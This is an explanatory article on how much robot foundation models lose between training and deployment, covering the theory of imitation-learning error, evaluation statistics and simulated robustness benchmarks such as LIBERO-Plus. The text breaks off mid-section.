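# How Much Robot Foundation Models Lose Between Simulation, the Laboratory and the Real World

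## What robot foundation models are and how a deployment gap is measured

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that controls a robot across many tasks after learning from a broad collection of recordings. Engineers program conventional industrial robots for one job and arrange the surroundings to suit it. Foundation models are meant for work in which the surroundings vary, such as clearing a table or folding laundry in a house the robot has never entered. Roboticists call the learned program that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into movements a policy. Most current policies learn mainly by imitation. A person controls the robot's movements directly, on site or from a distance (teleoperation), while a computer records the camera images and the motion of the joints. Each recording of a task done correctly is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts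 the network until its output resembles the person's movements.

A policy can do very well in the room where people recorded its demonstrations and noticeably worse in the next building, where the lighting, furniture, objects and camera height may all differ. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between training conditions and conditions of use, and the deployment gap is the performance that the robot loses because of it. The gap is hard to measure, partly because researchers score robots in different ways and partly because physical trials are so slow that most teams run few of them.

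### From camera images to movement

The dominant design is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and training it further to output robot actions. π0.7, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, is a good example because the paper *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes in detail how it was built.

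The model receives images from up to four cameras: one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one facing backward. Each camera supplies up to six frames taken a second apart, which gives the model a short memory. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt. The prompt contains the task ("clean up the kitchen"), the current step ("open the fridge door") and labels for the desired speed and quality. A pretrained backbone of 4 billion parameters, which began as Google's Gemma3 model, processes all these inputs together.

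A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, then turns the backbone's internal representation into movement. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 future joint commands, called an action chunk. On a robot that accepts 50 commands a second, a chunk covers one second, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before the model predicts again from fresh images. A simple controller pushes the joints towards each target. *π0.5* points out that in the company's earlier model, this controller is the only thing between the network and the motors, and no module plans a path or checks for collisions.

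Two other networks can assist π0.7 while it runs. One writes the next step in words. The other generates an image of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and updates it every four seconds or whenever the step changes.

Training searches for the parameters θ that maximise

E_D [ log π_θ( a_t:t+H | o_t−T:t , C_t ) ]

where a is the recorded action chunk, o the recent images and joint readings, C the prompt and D the whole set of recordings. In words, the score rises when the model gives a higher probability to the movement that the recording contains. Whether the task succeeded does not enter the formula directly. Ai and colleagues bring it in through the prompt: human annotators rate each recording from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, so that failed attempts can serve as training data too, and at run time the engineers simply set the quality label to 5 and the mistake label to "false".

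### Where the training data comes from

Teleoperated demonstrations on the robot that will be deployed, in the kind of place where it will work, are the most useful training data and the most expensive to collect. For π0.5, Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes, which supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from arms on fixed mounts, which staff could carry into a wider range of homes, from laboratory recordings of many other robots, and from web data such as captioned images and questions about them. The laboratory recordings included Open X-Embodiment, a pooled public dataset of more than a million recordings from 22 embodiments (particular robot bodies with their arms, hands, cameras and controllers).

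Other developers add video of people. The training set in *UniWAM* (2026) holds roughly 5,000 hours of robot recordings and 5,000 hours of recordings of human hands at work. π0.7 also uses human video, and it learns from robots' attempts during earlier tests and from interventions, in which a person takes over from a robot acting on its own.

The amount of robot data used for training has grown quickly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that several models released between late 2023 and early 2025 used about a million recorded episodes. Developers of frontier systems now report 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data. Ten thousand hours is a little over a year of continuous recording.

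### Three gaps that share a name

Researchers speak of a "gap" in at least three situations, and a number from one tells little about the others.

In the classic sim-to-real problem, a policy learns in a simulator, where practice costs little and cannot damage hardware, and then runs on a physical robot. Friction, contact and camera images differ somewhat from the simulated versions, so the robot performs worse than it did in simulation.

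Researchers also use simulators to evaluate policies, including ones trained almost entirely on real recordings, because hardware trials take too long. A wrong simulated score doesn't make the robot perform worse, but it gives researchers a false idea of how good the policy is. The score can be too high or too low. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the LBM Team at Toyota Research Institute (TRI), reports two tasks on which policies did better on real hardware than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the likely reason was that the simulator cut the trial off too early. When the team cut the real trials off at the same point, the real success rate fell to a similar level.

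The lab-to-field gap is the performance a real robot loses when it moves from the rooms where people collected its training data to the homes, warehouses or streets where it has to work. Published scores often don't include this loss because, as Black and colleagues observe, researchers typically test VLAs in environments that closely match the training data. A policy that learned in simulation and goes straight into an unfamiliar house can lose performance both from leaving simulation and from entering a new place.

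### The gap as a subtraction

For a policy moved to new conditions, the simplest measure is

gap = success rate under training-like conditions − success rate under new conditions

where the success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. The result is in percentage points. Many papers give a relative drop instead, which is the same difference divided by the starting rate, and the two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. The figures below are invented to show how.

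| | Training-like | New home | Drop in points | Relative drop | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 60% | 30 | 33% | 10% to 40% |
| Policy B | 40% | 20% | 20 | 50% | 60% to 80% |

Policy A loses more percentage points and its failures quadruple, but Policy B loses a larger share of its original success rate. In the new home, A is still three times as likely to finish the job, which is probably what a buyer would care about. Neither measure of the drop shows this, so a comparison needs to include both the starting and final success rates.

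The starting success rate depends partly on the experimenters' choices. The TRI team warns that absolute success rates vary with how hard the task is made, for instance by varying the objects' starting positions more widely, and it aimed for rates near 50% so that differences between policies would show. The starting rate also limits the size of the gap, since a policy that scores 15% on a task in the laboratory can lose at most 15 points in deployment.

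The measured gap also depends on the baseline. If a robot scores lower in a new kitchen than in the laboratory, the kitchen may be unfamiliar, or it may just have stiff drawers that would defeat any policy. Black and colleagues addressed this by training a second model on data from the test homes and running both models in the same rooms, so that awkward furniture would lower both scores. This is a better control than a laboratory score, but it requires collecting new data, and few teams use it.

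A test can be new, or zero-shot (run without training data from the test setting), with respect to the home, the object, the task or the robot, and a policy may handle one kind of novelty but fail at another. Ai and colleagues kept robot attempts from their generalisation tests out of the training data, but they concede that in such a large dataset it is hard to tell which tasks are truly unseen, because a related skill may be recorded under a different label. If some of the supposedly new tasks are partly familiar, the measured gap will be too small.

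### Success rate and task progress

Many recent studies report task progress, the share of a task's steps that the robot completed, instead of the success rate. In one chore used to evaluate π0.5, four dishes lie beside a sink, and the robot earns one point for each dish it picks up and one for each it places in the sink. A robot that puts away three dishes and never touches the fourth earns six of the eight points, or 75% progress, but the trial counts as a failure.

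Partial credit is useful because a success rate doesn't show how much of a task a policy completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, point out that a policy that completes 90% of a task and a policy that never moves both have a success rate of 0%. Graded scores also separate two policies in fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, cites a case in which it took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference, but only 18 trials with a continuous score.

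No fixed conversion links progress scores to success rates. In a shirt-folding test on a robot for which π0.7 had no folding data, Ai and colleagues scored the same trials both ways. The model reached 85.6% progress and 80% success, while ten experienced human teleoperators reached 90.9% and 80.6%. The difference between the measures was under 6 points for the model and about 10 for the people. On long tasks it can be far larger. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers that has not yet passed peer review, calculates that a policy that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If that policy stops at its first mistake, its average progress is about 63%.

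Comparing a success rate with a progress score can hide a large loss. For example, a model with a 75% success rate in the laboratory and a 75% progress score in the field would appear to have lost nothing. Progress scores from different teams cannot be compared directly either, because each team decides how many points a step is worth.

### What ten trials can establish

Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 trials out of 10. The true success rate, the one that would emerge from thousands of trials under the same conditions, could lie well away from 80%. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, a range constructed so that about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96, its two ends are

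[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 8 successes out of 10, this gives (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 49% to 94%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies the same formula to every possible result of ten trials. The range is 24% to 76% for 5 successes and 72% to 100% for 10.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 8 of 10 trials in the laboratory and 5 of 10 in a new home. The measured gap is 30 percentage points, but combining the two Wilson intervals by Newcombe's standard method puts the true gap anywhere from about −11 to +60 points. The data are therefore compatible with a very large loss or with none. Many published differences between policies are no better supported. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts at a pancake task and another in 11 of 17, which leaves an 11% chance that the second policy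 is better. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that reliably distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

Many of the real-robot studies surveyed in *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* ran 10 to 20 trials per task, and only 16.7% of the papers gave confidence intervals or anything comparable. The TRI LBM Team ran 50 trials per task, policy and condition, with operators who did not know which policy they were running. The team warned of a serious risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". Even with 50 trials, if a policy succeeds half the time, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. Averages over many tasks are more reliable than results on any one task, and a drop from 10 successes in 10 trials to 1 in 10 is too large to be noise,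 even in a small sample.

The interval also describes only repeated trials under one set of conditions, while the quantity of interest is usually an average over many places. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines performance as a mean over a distribution of real environments, from which the test environments must be a random sample. Ten trials in one kitchen sample only one environment, so they reveal a good deal about performance in that kitchen but very little about performance in kitchens generally.

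### Do robots face the largest mismatch?

Robots may be the setting in which an AI system's inputs in use differ most from its training data. People usually argue this by pointing to several differences between robots and chatbots.

One is the quantity of data. Language models learn from text that people had already written, whereas, according to *Teach and Grow* (2026), robot data does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that the Open X-Embodiment recordings contain about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language model's corpus. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) reports that the instructions in several widely used robot datasets are also highly repetitive and much narrower than ordinary speech.

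Robot data is also tied to a particular body and camera viewpoint. Text is the same on any computer, but a robot's camera images change when someone moves the camera, and a joint command that closes the gripper on a cup with one arm will miss it with a longer one. *WALL-SS* (2026), which presents a model that predicts video of a robot's surroundings, adds private recordings with the cameras placed as on the target robot because public data differed in both camera view and robot body.

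A robot's movements also change what its cameras show next, so a small error can lead to a situation that no demonstration contains, and errors may grow from there. The WALL-SS team therefore added recordings of missed contacts, misalignment and repeated grasps, which are rare in demonstrations by skilled teleoperators but common when an imperfect policy controls the robot.

This argument is not conclusive. Token counts measure the amount of data, and a small dataset can still cover a narrow job completely. An engineer can bolt a robot to a bench, fix the camera and the lighting, and get inputs almost identical to the training data, which nobody can do with the public's questions to a chatbot. VLAs also start from a backbone trained on an enormous number of web images, so their training covers new kitchens better than the hours of robot data alone would suggest. Language models that browse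 the web or edit files change their own next input, as robots do. The loss in the two fields cannot be compared directly, because success at putting away dishes and accuracy on written questions have no common scale. Robot trials can test a narrower prediction. If the argument is right, success should fall when only the camera, the room or the robot's body changes, and it should fall less for policies with more varied training data.

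## Theory: why small errors grow when a robot acts on its own

Even a robot that copies the expert (the person who gives the demonstrations) almost perfectly can make errors that lead it away from its training data. Theorists of imitation learning have calculated how much worse than the expert it can then perform. The gap depends heavily on the length of the task and on whether the robot can undo a mistake.

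### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic result. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the robot does something wrong. Suppose also that the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in those situations. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is therefore at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is at most Tε. After a mistake the proof assumes the worst and charges the full cost of 1 for every remaining step. The expected extra cost is then at most Tε at each of T steps, so

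J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run.

With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, a policy that loses one step per mistake would lose 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 steps per run on average. The bound is 200² × 0.001 = 40 steps, or a fifth of the task.

A policy loses the full 40 steps only if its mistakes come at the start. A policy with a 20% chance of going wrong at the first step and no chance later also averages 0.001 mistakes per step over 200 steps. If it never recovers, its expected loss is 0.2 × 200 = 40 steps. If the chance is instead 0.1% at every step, the expected loss is about 19 steps. That average is misleading, because about 82% of runs contain no mistake and the other 18% lose about 104 steps on average.

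The quadratic growth is not just the product of a loose proof. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. One error carries forward until another reverses it, and the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / 4ε + 1/2

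which comes to about 18 for the same T and ε.

Most physical tasks tolerate small errors better than the quadratic bound suggests. A gripper that arrives two millimetres to the left of a handle usually still closes on it, and the policy carries on from a nearly normal position. The bound is a worst case because it assumes no such recovery.

The length penalty can also shrink without any new kind of data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses plain imitation with a logarithmic training objective, the form given earlier for π0.7. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and one network handles every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to T, not T². In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

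Their main result assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, which is doubtful for robots. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that a robot often cannot copy a person in every situation because their senses and bodies differ. Such a robot is bound to make some mistakes, so they argue that it has to interact with its environment during training.

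### How DAgger reduces the bound

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the best-known way of using that interaction. In the method Ross and colleagues describe, engineers train a policy on the expert's demonstrations and then let it act. The expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reached, and the engineers add these examples to the dataset and train again. After many rounds, the data covers the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce, so the error rate in training is measured under the conditions the policy will meet.

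The resulting bound is

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert never needs more than one extra step to recover, u is 1 and the growing term is 0.2 in the example above. If recovery takes five extra steps, the term is 1. If a mistake ruins the rest of the task, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the term can return to 40. DAgger therefore removes the quadratic penalty only for mistakes that an expert could repair.

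The ε in this formula is also different because it measures error over all the situations collected, including the awkward ones, so it will often be higher than the error on clean demonstrations. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where mistakes break nothing. On physical robots, people usually take over only when something goes wrong, and these corrections are now an important part of real-world training.

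### Continuous actions can make errors grow exponentially

The 2010 proof treats each action as right or wrong, which suits button presses better than continuous motor commands. If the expert turns a joint to 30 degrees and the policy turns it to 30.01, that counts as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the probability of an exact mismatch can stay at 100% however many demonstrations the policy learns from, even as the mismatch shrinks towards zero. The old bound is useless when this probability, ε, is 1, so the paper studies the size of errors instead.

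They prove that some control problems exist in which the error during use is at least on the order of

min( 1.05^T × training error, a cap )

for every policy of a common type. These policies choose each action from the current situation alone, respond smoothly to small changes, and are either deterministic or add the same random noise everywhere. The factor 1.05^T doubles about every 14 steps and passes 17,000 at T = 200, though the cap, which depends on how smooth the policy is, stops the growth. The result holds for any training method that uses only demonstrations.

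A simplified version from the same paper explains why. Let x be the robot's deviation from the expert's path and u its correction, and suppose that

x_next = ±ρx + u

where ρ is greater than 1. The policy cannot know whether the sign is plus or minus, because the expert never left the path. Take ρ = 1.05 and a policy that corrects by u = −1.05x. If the sign is plus, the deviation disappears in one step. If it is minus, the deviation is multiplied by −2.1 at every step, and an error of 0.1 mm becomes about 167 mm after ten steps. Every smooth correction rule fails for one of the two signs.

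In the full theorem, the physical system is more benign because a deviation dies out if the robot does nothing, but the smooth policies still fail. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, random commands ended up doing better than learned policies that chose one action at a time. The policy's error in use also rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so a good score on recorded data did not reveal the problem. If the system is unstable on its own, the factor can be 2^T, and no method that learns only from expert demonstrations avoids it in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that ordinary imitation works well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

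### What action chunking changes

A policy that recomputes every command from the latest image keeps reacting to its own drift, and a wrong reaction makes the next drift larger. A robot carrying out an action chunk doesn't react to the drift until the chunk ends, and if the physical system is stable, the drift fades in the meantime. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that sufficiently long chunks keep the error when the robot acts on its own within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task is. Predicting 50 actions and carrying out only the first doesn't help.

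Zhang and colleagues call chunking "not a silver bullet" because their proof applies only to systems that are stable without feedback from the policy. An arm usually meets this condition if a low-level controller pulls it towards commanded positions, as π0.7's does, but a humanoid that must keep adjusting its balance to stay upright does not. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues propose slightly disturbing the expert's movements during some demonstrations and recording the commands the expert intended. The data then includes the expert's recoveries from small deviations, and nobody has to correct the policy round by round.

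Chunking also makes a robot slower to react when, for example, an object slips. At 50 commands a second, π0.7 moves for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before it responds to a new image.

Reducing compounding error may not be the main reason that chunking works in practice. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a simulated furniture-assembly task with demonstrations from two scripted experts. One script chose its actions from the current and previous states alone. Policies trained on at least 200 of its demonstrations succeeded most often when the robot replanned after every action. The other script also paused and repeated alignment movements, as people do, and policies trained on its demonstrations did better when the robot executed several actions at a time. A policy that sees only two frames cannot tell how long it has been pausing,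 so it may hover over a table leg until time runs out.

Compounding error did matter in these tests when data was scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the simpler script did best with four actions at a time. Three rounds of human corrections fixed missed insertions but did not stop the hovering. A policy with a longer memory and 1,000 demonstrations reached 93.2% while replanning often, against 90.6% for the best short-memory policy. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers another explanation, that chunking in effect averages predictions made at different moments. The causes probably vary by task, and a benefit from chunking does not by itself show that errors were growing exponentially.

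### The arithmetic of long tasks

Household jobs consist of many subtasks. If each subtask succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job with N subtasks succeeds with probability p^N. With 30 subtasks at 98% each, the whole job succeeds about 55% of the time (0.98^30). To reach 95% overall, each subtask must succeed about 99.8% of the time (0.95^(1/30)), which means cutting its failure rate from 2% to 0.17%. A robot would need about 1,750 attempts without a failure to establish that rate for one subtask with 95% confidence.

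Subtasks are rarely independent in practice, and the state in which one ends often makes the next harder. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a grasp that is fine for fetching a bottle but wrong for pouring from it. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) reports that a simulated humanoid walked through a door and then to a target in 71% of trials, although the product of the success rates for each task on its own is 89%. The robot sometimes left the doorway at an angle from which it could not see the target.

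Measured success on *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the formula predicts. The table compares measured success on one set of LADDER tasks with the success expected if each extra subgoal were as likely to succeed as a single-subgoal task.

| Subgoals | Low-level policy, measured | Expected if independent | GPT-Policy, measured | Expected if independent |
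|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | – | 85.4% | – |
| 2 | 28.1% | 80.3% | 87.0% | 72.9% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 57.7% | 48.8% | 45.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 35.4% | 20.6% |

The low-level policy's collapse is far too large to be noise. The better system's advantage over the formula's prediction at ten subgoals is less certain, because the single-subgoal success rate comes from only 48 episodes, and a small error in that rate grows when the rate is raised to the tenth power. The longer tasks may also contain harder subgoals.

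Retries are the main way a robot can do better than the formula predicts. If it notices every failure and gets one more attempt with the same 98% chance, each subtask succeeds 99.96% of the time and the 30-subtask job about 99% of the time. If it can retry only half of its failures, the job succeeds about 74% of the time. A retry helps only if the second attempt can turn out differently. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) analyses a policy that has no memory of its failures, so it receives the same input after a failed attempt and repeats the same strategy. If its first choice of strategy is right with probability ρ on each subtask, it completes N subtasks with probability at most ρ^N, however many times it tries.

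Demonstrations often don't show how to recover from mistakes. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) explains that the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a household-robot competition, learned only from successful runs, although its episodes lasted thousands of steps. Training for recovery can help. In *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), this training raised a planning model's success rate from 24.1% to 38.9% on tasks of up to ten subtasks and from 13.8% to 29.4% on longer ones.

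### What to expect in experiments

If new conditions raise the error rate per step, longer tasks should usually lose more success. Suppose a new kitchen raises ε from 0.001 to 0.003 and any mistake makes the task fail. Over 20 steps the success rate falls from 98% to 94%, and over 200 steps from 82% to 55%. Over 2,000 steps it falls from 14% to almost zero, a smaller drop in percentage points than over 200 steps because the success rate was already low.

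Geometric changes should do more harm than cosmetic ones. A moved camera, a higher table or a longer arm changes which movement is correct for a given image at every step, whereas a new tablecloth matters only if it changes the network's output. This prediction assumes, beyond what the theorems show, that the pretrained backbone is more robust to new colours than to new viewpoints. Policies trained on recoveries from errors or on widely spread demonstrations should lose less performance under either kind of change.

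These results don't give the size of the gap for a real robot. The T²ε bound is only an upper limit, so a policy that loses nothing and one that loses 40 steps can both satisfy it. The exponential result shows that errors can grow exponentially on some problems, but not that folding a shirt is one of them. To predict the gap from either result, an engineer would need the policy's error rate in the new home and the share of its mistakes that it could undo, and the only way to learn those is to run the robot there.

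## Tests that change one condition at a time

If the theory is right, moving the camera should lower a policy's success rate more than changing the tablecloth. To check this in a simulator, researchers take a policy with a high success rate under its training conditions, change one thing, run the same tasks again and record how many percentage points the success rate drops. The task and the policy stay the same, so the drop comes from the change. Researchers usually change the camera's position, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects, the robot's starting pose or the noise in the camera images. Some studies also reword the instruction, but some policies largely ignore instructions, which is a separate problem.

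### How LIBERO came to reward memorised movements

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a suite of simulated tabletop tasks for one robot arm. It was built in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, but VLA developers now use it as a general test of ability. They usually fine-tune a model on LIBERO's demonstrations of 40 tasks, run it 50 times on each task and report the success rate.

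In those runs, the camera, lighting, table and starting pose match the demonstrations, and the objects sit in nearly the same places. A policy can pass by learning the path the arm usually follows in each scene, without locating the object. Scores have also risen so high that they barely distinguish models. OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, reaches 76.5%, and a retuned version called OpenVLA-OFT reaches 97.1%.

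Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models and found signs that the high scores depend partly on memorised paths. For five of the models, adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference, but moving the target object caused a large drop. The team also blacked out the image from the main camera, which views the whole scene. Three models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs.

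Success fell almost to zero when the team blacked out every camera, so the policies were not simply replaying recordings. They seem to have learned to connect a familiar view with a familiar path, and that connection stops working when the view or the object's position changes.

### Which changes do the most damage

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues moved the scene camera back to as much as twice its original distance, swung it up to 75 degrees around the scene, or tilted it by 2 to 10 degrees. They shifted the arm's starting joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (about 6 to 29 degrees). They changed the light's colour, direction, highlights and shadows, drew new wall textures from a collection of 950, and blurred or distorted the images. To test layout, they moved the target object or added distractors.

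The table gives the success rate in per cent under each change. The last row is a simple average of the ten rows above it.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Image noise | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 19.3 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
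| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 76.3 | 91.6 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 63.9 | 17.6 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 39.4 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
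| Average | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

On average, the models lost about 60 points when the camera or the starting pose changed and about 30 when the lighting changed. The paper's abstract calls these changes modest, which fits a 2-degree tilt but not a camera at twice the distance. The average is only a rough guide because four of the ten rows are versions of OpenVLA.

Scores under standard conditions did not predict which models would still perform well when a condition changed. π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, scored 94.2% under standard conditions but 6.6% from new starting poses. π0-fast, a variant that outputs actions in a different format, scored almost nine points lower than π0 under standard conditions but handled the moved camera best of all the models.

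The clearest comparison in the table is between OpenVLA-OFT with and without its wrist camera. Removing the wrist view lowered its score by 1.8 points under standard conditions and by 43 points when the scene camera moved. The model also lost more under new lighting without the wrist view, and the three models that lost the most under new lighting (OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA) all use only the scene camera. The wrist camera did not help with new starting poses, where the version without it scored slightly higher. That makes sense, because the wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view changes too.

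### Newer models on the same tests

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six more recent models on the same 10,030 test configurations, three times each. Two of the six, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which learn to predict video or the effects of actions as well as the actions themselves. The researchers also graded how closely they could follow each model's official evaluation procedure, and they allow strict comparisons only between the three models they mark as faithful to that procedure.

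| Model | Status | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Average of six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | faithful | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 85.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | faithful | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 75.1 |
| FastWAM | faithful | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 70.7 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | near-reproduction | 97.9 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 93.7 | 78.8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | awaiting verification | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 73.9 |
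| Cosmos Policy | awaiting verification | 97.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 98.5 | 80.5 |
| Average | | 97.4 | 58.3 | 60.4 | 95.4 | 77.4 |

On these configurations, the ten models in the LIBERO-Plus study averaged 26% under camera changes, 27% from new starting poses and 67% under new lighting. The newer models average 58%, 60% and 95%. They have nearly closed the gap for lighting, but they still lose almost 40 points when the camera or the starting pose changes. (Wang, Rao and colleagues describe the starting-pose column as a change in the robot's appearance or embodiment, but what LIBERO-Plus alters is the arm's initial joint angles.)

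Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest score under standard conditions and fell to an average of 73.9% across the six changes. That row is still unverified, but the faithful rows show the same pattern. GR00T N1.7 beat π0.5 by 1.4 points under standard conditions and trailed it by 10 points when conditions changed.

The models also have different weaknesses. GR00T N1.7 does worst with new starting poses and FastWAM with a moved camera. Wang, Rao and colleagues don't attribute such differences to model design, because the models also differ in size, training data and the way they run.

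### Why a moved camera does more harm than a dim light

To pick up a cup, a policy has to convert the cup's position in the image into a position in the room. The conversion depends on the camera's position, which the policies in these tests don't receive. If the camera never moves during training, the network can learn a single fixed conversion.

Suppose the camera is one metre from the cup and someone turns the camera by 5 degrees. The cup's image shifts about as far as if the cup had moved 8.7 cm sideways (100 cm × tan 5°). A policy that still uses the old conversion will reach nearly 9 cm to the side of the cup, which is about as wide as a typical gripper opens. A 2-degree turn produces an error of 3.5 cm. In principle, a policy could use the shift of the table and the robot's base in the image to correct for the turn, but training with a fixed camera doesn't require it to learn this.

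Dimming the light changes the brightness of every pixel but leaves the cup in the same part of the image, so the movement the robot learned is still correct. The network only has to recognise a darker cup, and its pretrained backbone helps with that.

A new starting pose hurts performance for a related reason. The demonstrations all begin from roughly the same pose, so they don't show how to reach the cup from anywhere else. A policy that outputs movements relative to the arm's current position, and has learned only one path, will repeat that path from the new pose and end up off target by the initial offset.

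Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, isolated the effect of the scene camera by hiding the wrist image. They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations from a single camera position. The policy scored 91.1% from that position and 16.8% on the LIBERO-Plus camera tests. It scored 45.7% when the camera only tilted, 13.2% when the camera moved around the scene and 1.1% when the camera's distance changed. With the wrist image available, π0.5 scored 70.6% on the same tests in IndustrialVLA-Bench. The two studies used differently trained versions of π0.5, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the wrist image masks much of the policy's sensitivity to the scene camera.

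Training on more varied data recovers most of the success lost to camera changes, but little of the success lost to new starting poses. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while its success rate from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

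Huang and colleagues reset the simulator to moments from LIBERO's demonstrations and rendered each moment from two viewpoints. Training on these pairs raised their policy's success rate on the camera tests to 79.8%. They then added a penalty whenever the policy's predicted movements differed between the two views of the same moment, and success rose to 87.2% without falling from the original camera position. When they instead applied the penalty to views of different moments, success fell to 25.8%. The benefit therefore came from learning to take the same action in the same scene, whatever the viewpoint.

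### When a larger change does no more harm

LIBERO-Plus is not a fair test of whether losses grow steadily with the size of the change, because Fei and colleagues sorted its tasks into five difficulty levels by how well four models had done on them. Success was therefore bound to fall from one level to the next, at least for those models.

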